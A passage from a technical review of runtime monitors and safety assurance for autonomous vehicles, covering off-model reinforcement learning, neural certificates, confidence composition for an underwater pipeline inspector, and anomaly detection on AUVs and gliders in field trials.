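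A monitor can also help a machine keep working after its model turns out to be wrong. Platzer describes an early version for reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward. When the machine leaves the modelled conditions, it receives a penalty based on the size of the monitor's violation, which steers it back towards them. This worked in experiments but had no safety guarantee. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) provides a guarantee by giving the machine several candidate models, each with its own safety proof and monitors. The machine takes only actions that are safe under all the remaining candidates, and discards a candidate when measurements contradict it. One version chooses safe actions that will distinguish between the candidates.

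Suppose the car has three candidate models, with full braking of exactly 7, 5 and 3 m/s². At first it must assume the lowest value, which limits it to 11 m/s when it can see 20 m ahead. One cycle of hard braking distinguishes the models, since they predict speed drops of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 m/s. If the car measures a drop of 0.7 m/s, it can discard the other two models and drive at nearly 17 m/s. Because it speeds up only after it has evidence of grip, it stays safe even if the road is slick from the start.

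The guarantee requires one of the candidates to be accurate. On ice that allows only 1 m/s², the car would discard all three. The basic algorithm would then permit every action, because no candidate would be left to rule any out. The algorithm also never restores a discarded candidate, so if the road is dry during the test and slick a kilometre later, the car will be relying on the wrong model again.

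Fulton and Platzer tested the method only in simulation. In the main experiment, an adaptive cruise control had to keep its distance from the car in front while an unknown factor altered the effect of its acceleration commands. Over 1,000 training episodes it never violated the safety condition, and it had 204 fewer crashes than their earlier method. But the unknown factor stayed constant within each episode, so the experiment did not test a change in conditions during an episode. In a second simulation, a car had to cross an intersection occupied by another car and then avoid a pedestrian who might step into a crosswalk. The algorithm restored the full set of candidate models at the start of each new subtask, which would limit how long a wrongly discarded model stays out of use.

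*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) addresses a different weakness, which is that the proof itself may be unfinished. A neural certificate is a network that assigns a number to every state of the machine. If the number is negative in all unsafe states, and the controller never lets it fall from positive to negative, the machine stays safe. Engineers must verify that both conditions hold, and the work grows rapidly with the size of the network. For a certificate with eight layers of 16 neurons, a recent verification tool had not finished after two hours.

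Henzinger and colleagues check only the part of the certificate that the machine might soon need. At each step, their monitor computes a region containing every state the machine could reach within a short time, given limits on its control inputs. If the region touches an unsafe state, the monitor verifies the certificate along the nearby boundary where the certificate's value is zero. If the check fails, a backup can take over.

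Henzinger and colleagues tested this on a simulated satellite approaching another in orbit, from 323 random starting states. The checks averaged less than 16 ms per step, well within the 0.1 s control cycle. For the eight-layer certificate, the monitor found violations in 5 of the 323 runs when it looked 4 seconds ahead, and in 164 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. A violation is a flaw in the certificate somewhere in the region the satellite could reach in that time, not a collision. Looking further ahead finds more violations because that region is larger. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that a fail-safe may still react too late if the machine is already close to the edge of the certified region.

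They suggest that the method could be particularly valuable when the environment is uncertain or the model inaccurate. The satellite experiment offers little support for this, because it did not change the physics and the monitor uses the system model to predict which states are reachable. On the slick road, such a monitor would calculate the car's motion with braking of 7 m/s² and predict that it could stop in time.

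## An underwater pipeline inspector in murky water and strong current

A ModelPlex monitor suits a machine that can measure the quantities in its proof to within a known error, which an underwater vehicle often can't do. The vehicle's safety may depend on its true distance from a pipe, but it has only a sonar image and a neural network's reading of that image. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania therefore built monitors that estimate the probability that each verification assumption holds, and combined the estimates into a single measure of confidence that the safety proof still applies.

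The vehicle comes from Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. DOT&E's *Assured Autonomy* (2022) describes the aim as "continual assurance", in which engineers provide provisional assurance at design time, then monitor and update it as the system and its environment change. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) reports that teams from Pennsylvania and Vanderbilt University worked with Northrop Grumman on a vehicle that had to inspect a seafloor structure without a map of the area. When the first phase ended, DARPA still listed robustness to environmental changes as work for the second.

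### The vehicle and its safety proof

Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, a position paper from 2021, describe a vehicle with two sonars. One looks forward for obstacles and the other looks sideways at the pipeline. Three learned components use them:

- An obstacle detector finds obstacles in the forward image and estimates their size and the distance to the nearest one.
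- A perception network estimates the distance to the pipeline, and the vehicle's heading relative to it, from the side image.
- A neural-network controller turns these estimates into steering and speed commands.

The vehicle should follow the pipe at the distance that gives the sharpest sonar image. If it meets an obstacle, it must keep a set distance from the obstacle without losing track of the pipe.

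The team modelled the vehicle and its surroundings as a hybrid system and checked the model with Verisig, a tool that computes a set containing every state the vehicle could reach. The neural controller makes this difficult, because standard tools for hybrid systems expect differential equations. Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, used the fact that the sigmoid, the S-shaped function in many neurons, itself solves a simple differential equation, σ′ = σ(1 − σ). A network with L layers of N neurons can therefore become a hybrid system with L + 1 modes and 2N states. Verisig joins it to the model of the vehicle, and an existing tool computes the reachable states. The result has the form

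ξ(X₀) ⇒ ψ(x(t)) for all t ≥ 0

If the starting states X₀ satisfy the condition ξ, the state x(t) satisfies the safety property ψ from then on. The water's effects are not in this formula but in the equations of motion, which Verisig takes as known.

Proofs of this kind are hard to extend over long periods. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues explain in *Verisig 2.0* that verification tools enclose the true set of reachable states in a simpler, slightly larger shape. The excess accumulates from step to step until the tool can no longer rule out a collision.

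A related proof from Vanderbilt shows how much engineers may have to simplify. Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, verified obstacle avoidance for a simulated pipeline inspector 2 m long that travelled at an average of 1.5 m/s. They replaced the forward sonar with a small neural network and the vehicle's nonlinear dynamics with a linear model. The linear model's position differed from the simulator's by about 0.6 m on average. Each starting state could vary by only 0.0001 in either direction. In three of the four scenarios, which lasted up to 30 seconds, the vehicle provably stayed more than 2 m from the obstacle's centre. In the other, it started within 17 m of the obstacle, and after 11 seconds the computed set of states touched the forbidden zone. That result was inconclusive because the set also contains states the vehicle might never reach.

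The Pennsylvania team left the perception network out of their proof because it was too complex to verify. They assumed instead that the network's distance and heading readings would stay within a fixed error bound.

### What murky water and a current break

The position paper lists six of the assumptions behind the proof. The last column below follows from the two problems the paper names: particles degrade the sonar images, and the current changes how the vehicle responds to commands.

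| | Assumption | What can break it |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | The vehicle's true state is among the starting states that passed verification | Either change, indirectly |
| A2 | The vehicle moves as the dynamics model predicts, within an error bound | Strong current |
| A3 | The error in the distance to an obstacle stays within a bound | Murky water |
| A4 | The errors in range and heading to the pipeline stay within bounds | Murky water |
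| A5 | The detector misses no obstacles | Murky water |
| A6 | The detector reports no obstacles that aren't there | Murky water |

Over time, one kind of trouble can lead to the other. *Underwater Embodied Intelligence for Autonomous Robots* (2026), a review, describes how a small perception error can affect planning and control, and then change what the sensors observe next. For example, if murky water makes the pipe seem farther away than it is, A4 fails first. The controller then steers towards the pipe, which may take the vehicle outside the verified states, so that A1 fails as well.

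A monitor that required all six assumptions at all times would be safe but raise needless alarms. If each assumption independently had a 95% chance of holding, all six would hold together only 74% of the time, while a set of four would hold 81% of the time. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore propose an assumption effect analysis, in which engineers determine when violating each assumption could make the vehicle unsafe. They adapted it from hazard analysis, in which engineers do the same for component failures.

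A1, A2 and A4 always matter. When the detector reports no obstacle, the vehicle doesn't use an obstacle distance and cannot be reacting to a false detection, so A3 and A6 are irrelevant. A missed obstacle is still dangerous, so A5 matters. When the detector does report an obstacle, A3 and A6 matter and A5 does not. The condition for safety is

(no obstacle detected ∧ A1 ∧ A2 ∧ A4 ∧ A5) ∨ (obstacle detected ∧ A1 ∧ A2 ∧ A3 ∧ A4 ∧ A6)

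The formula printed in the position paper swaps A5 and A6, which contradicts the paper's own explanation. The paper defines A6 as "if the detector reports an obstacle, the true distance is below δ", which is automatically true when the detector reports nothing. A monitor built from the printed formula would therefore ignore missed obstacles when the vehicle had detected none. Even the corrected condition works for only one obstacle at a time, since detecting one doesn't rule out missing another.

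Some of these assumptions also tend to fail together. A single blurry sonar image can cause a missed or false obstacle detection and a meaningless distance reading. The position paper therefore recommends one joint probability model for all the assumptions about the same component.

### From assumptions to monitors

Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues turned the proposal into a working method called confidence composition (CoCo) in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021). In CoCo, engineers verify the system under explicit assumptions, build a monitor for each assumption, calibrate the monitors on recorded data and combine their outputs.

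For the first step, they divide the possible starting states and model parameters into small boxes and try to verify each one separately. The boxes that pass make up the assumption. The pipeline study has no obstacles and needs only two assumptions. The state assumption requires the vehicle's distance from the pipe and its heading to lie in the verified region. The model assumption requires the last four observations to fit the models of the vehicle's motion and measurements, so it covers A2 and part of A4.

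A particle filter monitors the state assumption. It keeps many guesses, called particles, of the vehicle's distance and heading. It moves each particle according to the dynamics model and gives more weight to those that match the sonar readings. The monitor outputs the fraction of the total weight held by particles in the verified region.

The model assumption needs a different test, because no sensor measures whether a model is valid. Carpenter, Ivanov and colleagues (2021), in *ModelGuard*, check whether the model could have produced a recorded trace of commands and responses:

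1. The software picks random values for the model's unknown parameters and runs the model on the recorded commands.
2. If the output is within an allowed error ε of the observed response, the trace is consistent with the model. This verdict is certain, because one explanation is enough.
3. If the output misses by D, which is more than ε, the software also rules out nearby parameter values. The model's output changes by at most L times the change in its parameters, so every value within (D − ε)/L must also miss.
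4. The software repeats this with new values. If it finds no match, it labels the trace inconsistent and gives a statistical estimate of the share of the parameter space that it has ruled out.

The underwater vehicle's model had four unknown parameters, with L = 64 and ε = 0.19. A sample that missed by 0.83 would rule out values within 0.01 in each dimension, or about 0.4% of the parameter space. The software therefore needs far more samples to be confident that a trace is inconsistent than to find a match. Carpenter and colleagues found that the software could identify a consistent trace in less than half a second, but took too long to confidently identify an inconsistent one for use during operation. They suggest that a vehicle could treat a trace as suspect if the software doesn't find a match quickly.

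ModelGuard was tested on 36 traces from an underwater simulator, half of them recorded with a damaged fin. It labelled 21 traces consistent with its model, so at least three of the 18 traces with damage passed. Those verdicts are correct in the sense that the model could have produced the traces, perhaps because the damage had little effect on those manoeuvres, but they are missed alarms for an operator who wants to know whether the fin is damaged.

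CoCo uses the result to score the model assumption, giving it a 1 when the trace is consistent. For other traces, the CoCo paper describes the score as the share of the parameter space found inconsistent. This share presumably has to be subtracted from 1 to express confidence that the model is valid. Otherwise, a model found inconsistent across nearly all of the parameter space would score almost as high as one with a consistent trace.

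### Calibrating the monitors

Neither monitor's raw output is a reliable probability. CoCo corrects each one with Platt scaling, a standard method that fits two numbers, c and d, to past outputs and records of whether the assumption held:

m′ = 1 / (1 + exp(c · log(m/(1 − m)) + d))

Here m is the raw output and m′ is the corrected one. With c = −1 and d = 0, the output stays the same. With c = −0.5 and d = 0, an output of 0.9 becomes 0.75, which would suit a monitor that tends to be overconfident. Engineers can fit each monitor on its own data, so separate teams can develop the monitors.

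Ruchkin and colleagues measure what error remains in several ways. For a monitor M of an assumption A, the expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the output and the true frequency, and the conservative calibration error (CCE) is the largest overestimate:

ECE = E[ |Pr(A | M) − M| ]

CCE = max over p of [ p − Pr(A | M = p) ]

The maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap in either direction. Suppose a monitor outputs 0.9 half the time and 0.5 the other half, and the assumption holds in 80% of the first cases and 70% of the second. Its ECE is 0.15, its MCE is 0.2 and its CCE is 0.1. The CCE excludes the larger gap because that gap is an underestimate, which can cause a false alarm but not a missed one. A monitor with a CCE of zero or less never overestimates the probability that the assumption holds, and is called conservative.

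Calibration alone doesn't make a monitor useful. If an assumption holds 70% of the time, a monitor that always outputs 0.7 is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish a safe moment from an unsafe one. The study therefore also reports the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen safe moment scores higher than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

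### Multiplying two confidences

The simplest way to combine the monitors is to multiply their outputs. If the state monitor gives 0.9 and the model monitor 0.8, the combined confidence is 0.72. This would be exactly right if both monitors were perfectly calibrated and the two assumptions were independent.

CoCo includes a theorem for imperfect monitors. If their maximum calibration errors are at most e₁ and e₂, then

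Pr(both assumptions hold | product = x) ≥ max(0, x − e₁) · max(0, x − e₂)

With errors of 0.1 each and x = 0.72, the proved lower bound is 0.62², or about 0.38. The bound is this low because the theorem uses only the product of the two outputs. Outputs of 0.72 and 1 would give a product of 0.72, so the theorem guarantees only that each output was at least 0.72. Perfect calibration would raise the bound only to about 0.52.

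A vehicle that kept both outputs could do better. With readings of 0.9 and 0.8, the assumptions have at least a 0.8 and a 0.7 chance of holding, provided that each bound remains valid once the other reading is known. The chance that both hold is then at least 0.5 (0.8 + 0.7 − 1), even if the assumptions are not independent.

The theorem has two independence conditions:

- Once the combined confidence is known, learning whether one assumption holds gives no further information about the other.
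- Once a monitor's own output is known, the combined confidence gives no further information about that monitor's assumption.

A separate bound on the product's ECE also requires that knowing the combined confidence doesn't increase the variance of either monitor's output. Ruchkin and colleagues report that this condition always held in their experiments and that the assumptions were approximately independent. They proved the bounds for only two assumptions, but the full mission needs four or five at a time.

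They also call independence a conservative simplification unless the assumptions share a cause of violation. But when one cause breaks both assumptions at once, multiplying their probabilities underestimates the chance that both hold, which is conservative. If murky water breaks both on 10% of dives and nothing else breaks either, both hold on 90% of dives, while the product is 0.81. The product is too optimistic when the assumptions tend to fail at different times. If each holds half the time but they never hold together, the product is 0.25 and the true probability is zero.

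A shared cause is more dangerous when it distorts the input to both monitors, which can happen here because both use the same sonar readings. Suppose murky water adds a steady 5 m to every range reading, so a vehicle 9 m from the pipe appears to be 14 m away. The particle filter would place it at 14 m, and ModelGuard could classify the readings as consistent, because a vehicle 14 m away would produce nearly the same readings. Both monitors' confidence could stay high while the vehicle was too close to the pipe.

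### From assumptions to safety

Engineers ultimately want the probability that the vehicle is safe. Ruchkin and colleagues prove two bounds that connect it to the combined confidence.

The conservative bound is simpler. If the assumptions are sufficient for the safety proof, the vehicle is safe whenever they hold and may still be safe when they fail, so safety is at least as likely as the assumptions. Therefore, if the combined confidence overestimates the assumptions' probability by at most e, it also overestimates the probability of safety by at most e.

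The bound on average error needs more. The expected calibration error for safety is at most

r₁ + r₂ + e₃

Here e₃ is the combined monitor's ECE for the assumptions, and r₁ and r₂ are upper bounds on how often the vehicle stays safe outside the conditions of the proof. The bound r₁ applies to behaviour that the model doesn't represent, and r₂ to behaviour that it represents but the assumptions exclude. If the vehicle often stayed safe in such cases, low confidence would be a poor indicator of danger and would mostly cause false alarms.

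Both results depend on the independence conditions when engineers derive the combined monitor's error from the individual monitors. The bounds are only partly proven, because Verisig supplies a proof about the model but the monitors' errors are statistical estimates from recorded runs. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* states that calibration "does not turn empirical thresholds into formal guarantees".

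### The simulated trial

The CoCo study used a detailed underwater simulator in place of a real vehicle, and a simpler linear model for the proof. The vehicle began 12 to 22 m from the pipe, heading towards it at an angle of 5 to 25 degrees, and had to turn sharply left. It counted as safe at a given moment if it stayed between 10 and 50 m from the pipe, within range of the side sonar, for the next 30 seconds. Some starting positions were outside the verified region, and each run had a 33% chance of a stuck fin that limited how fast the vehicle could turn.

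Some of these starts left the controller little time to act. At 1.5 m/s, the average speed in the Vanderbilt study, a vehicle 12 m from the pipe and heading towards it at 25 degrees would cross the 10 m limit in about three seconds, and the controller issued a command only every two seconds.

The team recorded 194 runs and made a prediction for each of the first 20 seconds of every run, 3,880 in all. They calibrated the monitors on a random half of the data, tested them on the other half, and repeated this 20 times. Besides the product, they tried its square, an average weighted towards the less variable monitor, and two methods that learn from joint records of both monitors: logistic regression and a Bayesian combination that updates its estimate over time. The table shows how well each predicted safety, first with neutral calibration and then with calibration that penalises overconfidence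 more heavily.

| Monitor | AUC (neutral) | ECE (neutral) | CCE (neutral) | ECE (conservative) | CCE (conservative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State monitor | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Model monitor | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Product | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.31 | −0.08 |
| Squared product | 0.82 | 0.24 | −0.04 | 0.47 | −0.16 |
| Weighted average | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
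| Logistic regression | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Bayesian combination | 0.92 | 0.14 | 0.22 | – | – |

The product ranked safe and unsafe moments only slightly better than the state monitor alone, with an AUC of 0.82 against 0.80. The model monitor was much weaker, with an AUC of only 0.68 even for predicting whether its own assumption held. This is discouraging for a vehicle in a strong current, because the model monitor is the one that would have to detect the changed dynamics.

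The Bayesian combination was clearly the best at ranking, though its calibration was worse than the product's. It also requires joint recordings of both monitors and the true state of the assumptions, so engineers lose the advantage of developing each monitor separately. Ruchkin and colleagues compare it with ReSonAte, a framework that estimates risk similarly.

The vehicle stayed safe in only 6% of cases where the assumptions failed. This close link between failed assumptions and loss of safety helps explain why the monitors predicted safety as well as they did, but the link depends on the scenario. Every run required a sharp turn near the pipe, so a stuck fin threatened safety almost at once. On a straight stretch 30 m from the pipe, the same fault might do no harm for minutes, and an alarm about it would more often be false.

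The theorems add little at the measured error levels, so the case for CoCo on this vehicle rests mainly on the experiment. The average maximum calibration errors were 0.41 for the state monitor and 0.32 for the model monitor. With these errors, the theorems guarantee a probability of only about 0.12 that both assumptions hold when the product is 0.72, and only about 0.40 even when the product is 1.

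That experiment's 3,880 predictions came from only 194 runs, and predictions a second apart in one run are likely to be similar. If the random split put parts of the same run in both halves, the test was easier than a new dive would be. The study also gives no alarm threshold, so it has no rates of missed or false alarms, and it doesn't report how many seconds of warning the vehicle would get.

### The price of conservative tuning

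The conservative setting changes the weight λ in the function that Platt scaling minimises. At λ = 0.5, errors in both directions count equally. At 0.8, confidence in an assumption that turns out to be false counts four times as much as doubt about one that turns out to be true. If an assumption holds 80% of the time and the monitor has no other information, raising λ from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the best output from 0.8 to 0.5.

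Conservative tuning lowered the product's CCE from 0.184 to −0.08, so on average it no longer overestimated safety at any confidence level. But its ECE rose from 0.107 to 0.31. Since the remaining errors were underestimates, the output was about 31 percentage points too low on average. When the chance of safety was 90%, the output might be about 0.6, and a vehicle that raised the alarm below 0.7 would abandon the inspection unnecessarily.

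The product's AUC stayed at 0.82 after tuning, so the monitor was no better at distinguishing danger from safety. Operators could get much the same alarms from the neutral version by raising the alarm threshold. Conservative tuning does give them a number they can treat as a cautious estimate of the chance of safety, at least in conditions like those in the data.

Conservative tuning doesn't always reduce overconfidence. The same study included the mountain car, a standard test in which an underpowered car must build up speed to climb a hill. Conservative tuning left the product's CCE almost unchanged in this test, at 0.18, while its ECE rose from 0.13 to 0.22. The model monitor's output became more conservative on average but less conservative above 0.9, where overconfidence matters most. Ruchkin and colleagues conclude that calibration methods with guaranteed conservatism are still needed,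 and suggest using the confidence as an early warning rather than as the final decision on safety.

### Why a stuck fin is not a current

The trial shows that CoCo can predict trouble from bad starting positions and a stuck fin. It included no murky water, current or obstacle, so it did not test detector assumptions A3, A5 or A6.

A stuck fin and a current both change how the vehicle responds to commands. The fin limits how fast the vehicle turns, while a steady current can carry it sideways even though its heading and its speed through the water look normal. If a current of 0.5 m/s pushed straight towards the pipe, a vehicle travelling parallel to it at a distance of 20 m would reach the 10 m limit in 20 seconds. ModelGuard's own underwater test compared only headings and speeds, so it might miss this drift if the speed sensor measured motion through the water. CoCo's version also uses the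 range to the pipe, which should reveal the drift as long as the sonar is accurate, but the sonar might not be accurate in murky water with a current.

The calibration is also specific to the mixture of faults in the recorded runs. A calibrated confidence of 0.9 means the assumption holds nine times for every time it fails. If failures become three times as common relative to successes, and the monitor responds to them as before, the ratio falls to three to one and the true probability is 75%. The error can be much larger for a new kind of violation that barely affects the monitor's output. CoCo is meant to detect when other assumptions fail, but its calibration, like other statistical guarantees, assumes no distribution shift.

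Later work offers two ways to reduce this dependence. Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, studied the same pipeline task and measured the margin in each run. A vehicle that stays at least 12 m from the pipe has a 2 m margin over the 10 m minimum. If a change in conditions moves its path by at most 1.5 m, at least 0.5 m of margin remains. They use this idea to bound how much the risk can grow between the simplified model and the detailed simulator. Engineers still have to know how far the paths differ, so for a new current they must collect runs in that current or assume a limit on its effect.

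Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, build a model that gives perception errors ranges of probabilities instead of exact values, and verify the worst case within those ranges. They then use data from the new environment to estimate the probability that its error probabilities fall within the ranges. If the model guarantees safety on 95% of runs, and the new data give an 80% probability that the model covers the murky water, the overall probability of safety is at least 0.8 × 0.95 = 76%. They tested the method on a synthetic navigation task and a mountain car with a camera, but not under water. The method requires recordings from the new environment that include the vehicle's true state, so it can help engineers decide whether to send a vehicle back into murky water, but not whether to send it there for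 the first time.

CoCo also doesn't specify what the vehicle should do when its confidence falls. The individual monitors could help, because low confidence in the model suggests a current or a fault, while low confidence in perception suggests a problem with the sonar. In their position paper, Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using this information to choose a response, but they don't design one. The choice is not simple even in their own trial, because a vehicle with a stuck fin can't use the obvious fallback of turning more sharply away when it gets too close to the pipe.

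## Underwater vehicles in field trials and simulators

The simulated pipeline inspector was not tested in murky water or currents, so its trial did not show how well a monitor handles either. Other teams have measured some of these effects at sea, on vehicles that stayed out for days or weeks. They found that a vehicle can report how murky the water is and detect many of its own faults. But most of these teams did not connect their monitors to a safety guarantee, and most of the problems the monitors detected were changes in the vehicle itself.

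### What particles and currents do

*Remote Awareness of Image Quality for Multiweek Shore-Launched AUV Surveys* (Bodenmann, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes how suspended particles degrade seabed photographs. Particles scatter some of the lamp's light away before it reaches the camera, which weakens the image. They scatter other light back into the camera, which adds haze, and deflect some slightly, which causes blur. The water also absorbs some of the light.

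If absorption and scattering remove light at a combined rate of c per metre, a camera with a lamp at height h receives only a fraction e^(−2ch) of the light it would in perfectly clear water, because the light travels down and back up. Descending from 5 m to 4 m makes the returning light about 2.7 times as strong in murky water with c = 0.5, even before allowing for the spread of the beam, but only about 10% stronger in clear water with c = 0.05.

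A vehicle's model may omit the velocity of the current. Drag depends on speed through the water, while the mission usually depends on speed over the seabed. A vehicle moving over the seabed at 1.5 m/s with a 0.5 m/s current behind it moves through the water at only 1.0 m/s. Drag grows roughly with the square of speed, so a controller that ignores the current will overestimate the drag by a factor of about 2.25.

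### Sending image quality to shore

In September and October 2022, the Southampton team sent Autosub Long Range (also known as Boaty McBoatface) to photograph three sites in the North Sea. It travelled 1,013 km in 21 days without a support ship. The satellite link was too slow for full images, so the vehicle sent a score for image quality.

The vehicle projects a laser line onto the seabed and photographs it. The score is the brightness of the brightest pixel in a 10-pixel-wide strip down the middle of the raw image. Murky water returns less laser light, which lowers the score. The team used the average brightness of a flash photograph only to check that the flash was working. That average would be a poor substitute for the score because haze brightens the picture while hiding the seabed.

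On this camera, images that scored around 500 were unusable. Images that scored 1,000 clearly showed rocks and sand ripples, and at 5,000 the murkiness had almost no effect. The scale came from an earlier cruise, and a different camera would need a new one.

After each dive, the vehicle surfaced and sent the scores for 54 periods of the dive, with its average and minimum height in each. At the Miller oilfield, the first dive at 5 m produced poor scores, but the vehicle had stayed at least 4.4 m above the seabed, so the pilots lowered it to 4.6 m for the next dive and 4 m for the one after. The change to 4.6 m made no noticeable difference, perhaps because the water had changed too, but the change to 4 m clearly improved the images.

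At the North West Hutton oilfield, the scores were also poor. The remedy for murky water was to fly lower, but the pilots stayed at 5 m to keep the vehicle clear of old structures that stuck up from the seabed.

The score was not connected to a safety guarantee. The pilots' protocol allowed a lower altitude only if the vehicle had kept close to its set height and other information suggested the descent was safe. The pilots could make this engineering judgement only between dives, one of which lasted 12 hours.

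At the third site, a separate monitor protected the vehicle directly by ending the dive after the vehicle had flown below its minimum height for more than 10 seconds. The cause was a deep hollow where the seabed changed suddenly, but the pilots could not tell this from the compressed data and made no more dives there. Bodenmann and colleagues suggest that a vehicle could eventually use the score to adjust its own height. Its software would then have to balance image quality against clearance, as the pilots did.

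### Detecting a dive that has gone wrong

In September 2013, an underwater vehicle operated by the Monterey Bay Aquarium Research Institute (MBARI) became nose-heavy after the screw that shifts its battery to balance it failed. The vehicle sank to the bottom with its elevators, the horizontal tail fins, set to pull up as hard as they could. Its existing software took about 53 minutes to identify the problem. The vehicle washed up on a beach 27 hours later.

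Raanan, Bellingham and colleagues, in *A Real-time Vertical Plane Flight Anomaly Detection System*, describe a detector that compares what the vehicle is trying to do with how it responds:

1. While the vehicle repeatedly dives and climbs, the software averages the elevator angle. This average shows how much correction the vehicle needs to stay balanced.
2. It then sets limits on either side of the average. In the first trial the average was about 4.4° and the margin 10°, so an angle below −5.6° meant that the vehicle was trying hard to pull up.
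3. If the nose nevertheless stays more than 30° down, or the vehicle keeps sinking faster than 0.1 m/s, for three consecutive 5-second periods, the detector raises an alarm. A matching test covers a vehicle that keeps rising when it tries to dive.

When the team replayed the 2013 data, the detector raised the alarm about one minute into the final descent. The team then ran it at sea from January to March 2015, in deployments of more than 11 days. During one deployment, the vehicle dropped its emergency weight in rough seas to improve its satellite reception. This left its tail too buoyant, and on later dives the nose dropped past 40° until a pump adjusted the buoyancy. The detector flagged these dives correctly, although the vehicle was not in danger.

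The average elevator angle was also useful by itself. When it rose from 2.9° to 4.5° in 24 hours in March, engineers traced the change to a worn mechanism that was letting the battery creep backwards. The detector's alarm could easily have missed such a slow change, because the software kept resetting the limits around the latest average.

All these anomalies began in the vehicle. A steady horizontal current does not change the vehicle's pitch or sinking rate, so this detector would probably miss it. The team chose the limits from records of normal dives and sent the alarms to people on shore. The team did not prove anything about safety and reported no rates of missed or false alarms.

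### Telling a current from a fault

An underwater glider has no propeller. It changes its buoyancy to sink and rise, and its wings turn some of that movement into forward motion. It typically travels at 0.25 to 0.35 m/s, so an ordinary current can cancel its progress, and pilots may find it hard to tell whether the glider is damaged or the water is moving. Anderlini, Harris and colleagues (2020), in *Autonomous detection of the loss of a wing for underwater gliders*, report that two British gliders each lost a wing mid-mission and that their pilots learned of the damage only when they retrieved the gliders.

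Suppose a glider is heading north and moving at 0.10 m/s over the ground. It could be swimming normally at 0.25 m/s against a current of 0.15 m/s, or it could be damaged and swimming at 0.10 m/s in still water. If it turns south, the healthy glider will move at 0.40 m/s over the ground and the damaged one still at 0.10 m/s. Software can therefore tell the two cases apart when the glider changes heading.

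*Anomaly Detection of Underwater Gliders Verified by Deployment Data* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea with a model in which velocity over the ground equals the current plus the glider's own velocity. The model represents the current as a combination of four smooth patterns. The software adjusts its estimates of the current and the glider's own speed until the predicted path matches the real one. If the estimated speed falls outside its normal range, the software flags a possible fault.

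Before it reports the fault, it compares its estimate of the current, F_L, with the glider's own estimate, F_M:

p = |F_M − F_L| / (2 × the highest current speed in either estimate so far)

If p exceeds a threshold, the software treats the alarm as false, because its estimate of the current is evidently too inaccurate for judging the glider's speed.

In *General Anomaly Detection of Underwater Gliders Validated by Large-scale Deployment Datasets*, Yang, Lembke and colleagues (2023) tested software that detects anomalies in glider deployments. In one deployment, in 2021, a shark attacked a glider called Stella, which lost a wing and came back with a tooth in its hull. Pilots later put the attack at about 16:00 on 7 July, and the software detected a drop in speed at about 18:00. The team tested the software on four more deployments, in which the likely causes of anomalies included shark strikes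 and remoras, fish that attach themselves to a glider. The alarm times broadly matched the pilots' accounts. For one glider, the team also simulated live detection from the reduced data it had sent by satellite, and the alarm came about seven hours later than with the full data.

The check for false alarms is much weaker evidence. The difference between two velocities cannot be larger than the sum of their speeds, so p cannot exceed 1. The 2022 study used thresholds of 0.6 and 0.7, but the 2023 study set the threshold at 1.0 for all four gliders, so the check could not reject any alarm.

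Even with a lower threshold, the check could reject a real fault. A glider estimates the current from the gap between its predicted and actual surfacing positions. If remoras slow the glider and its navigation doesn't allow for this, the slowdown will distort its estimate of the current. The two estimates then disagree because of the fault, and the software may classify the alarm as false. Yang and colleagues list the effect of anomalies on the estimated current as future work.

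The distinction between a fault and an environmental change is also less clear at sea than in the model. *An innovative marine growth detection system for underwater gliders* (Anderlini, Alcaraz Real-Arce and colleagues, 2021) describes how organisms growing on the hull can slow a glider until it stops responding and needs immediate recovery. The growth comes from the environment, but the model represents it as a loss of the glider's own speed.

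Neither study by Yang's team reports a false-alarm rate or ties the alarm to a safety guarantee. The alarm prompts a pilot to investigate.

### ReSonAte and a running estimate of risk

*ReSonAte*, by Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, connects monitors to a hazard analysis to estimate how often the vehicle would have an accident in the current conditions. This gives the operator a measure of danger, which an alarm about a slow glider or a blurred image does not. CoCo, by contrast, estimates whether the assumptions behind a proof still hold.

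It uses a bow-tie diagram, a standard tool in risk analysis. Threats are on the left, the loss of control is in the middle, and the consequences are on the right. Barriers between them can stop one event from leading to the next. In the main example, a simulated car faces two threats, a pedestrian crossing and another vehicle in its path. The neural network driving the car is the barrier against both. If it fails, the car approaches the obstruction too fast, and automatic emergency braking is the last barrier before a collision.

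Ordinary bow-tie diagrams are fixed at design time. ReSonAte updates the risk as follows:

1. Engineers identify the conditions that could weaken each barrier, such as rain, a blurred camera or a high reading from an out-of-distribution detector.
2. They simulate one threat at a time under varied conditions and count the failures. If a barrier failed k times in n scenes with a given condition, they estimate its chance of failure as (k + 1)/(n + 2). A barrier that never failed in 300 scenes still gets a failure probability of about 0.3%.
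3. They combine the estimates for separate conditions into one formula for each barrier.
4. While the vehicle is operating, the software inserts the observed conditions into the formulas. It multiplies the rate of each threat by the chance that its barrier fails, adds the results, and multiplies the total by the chance that the last barrier fails too.

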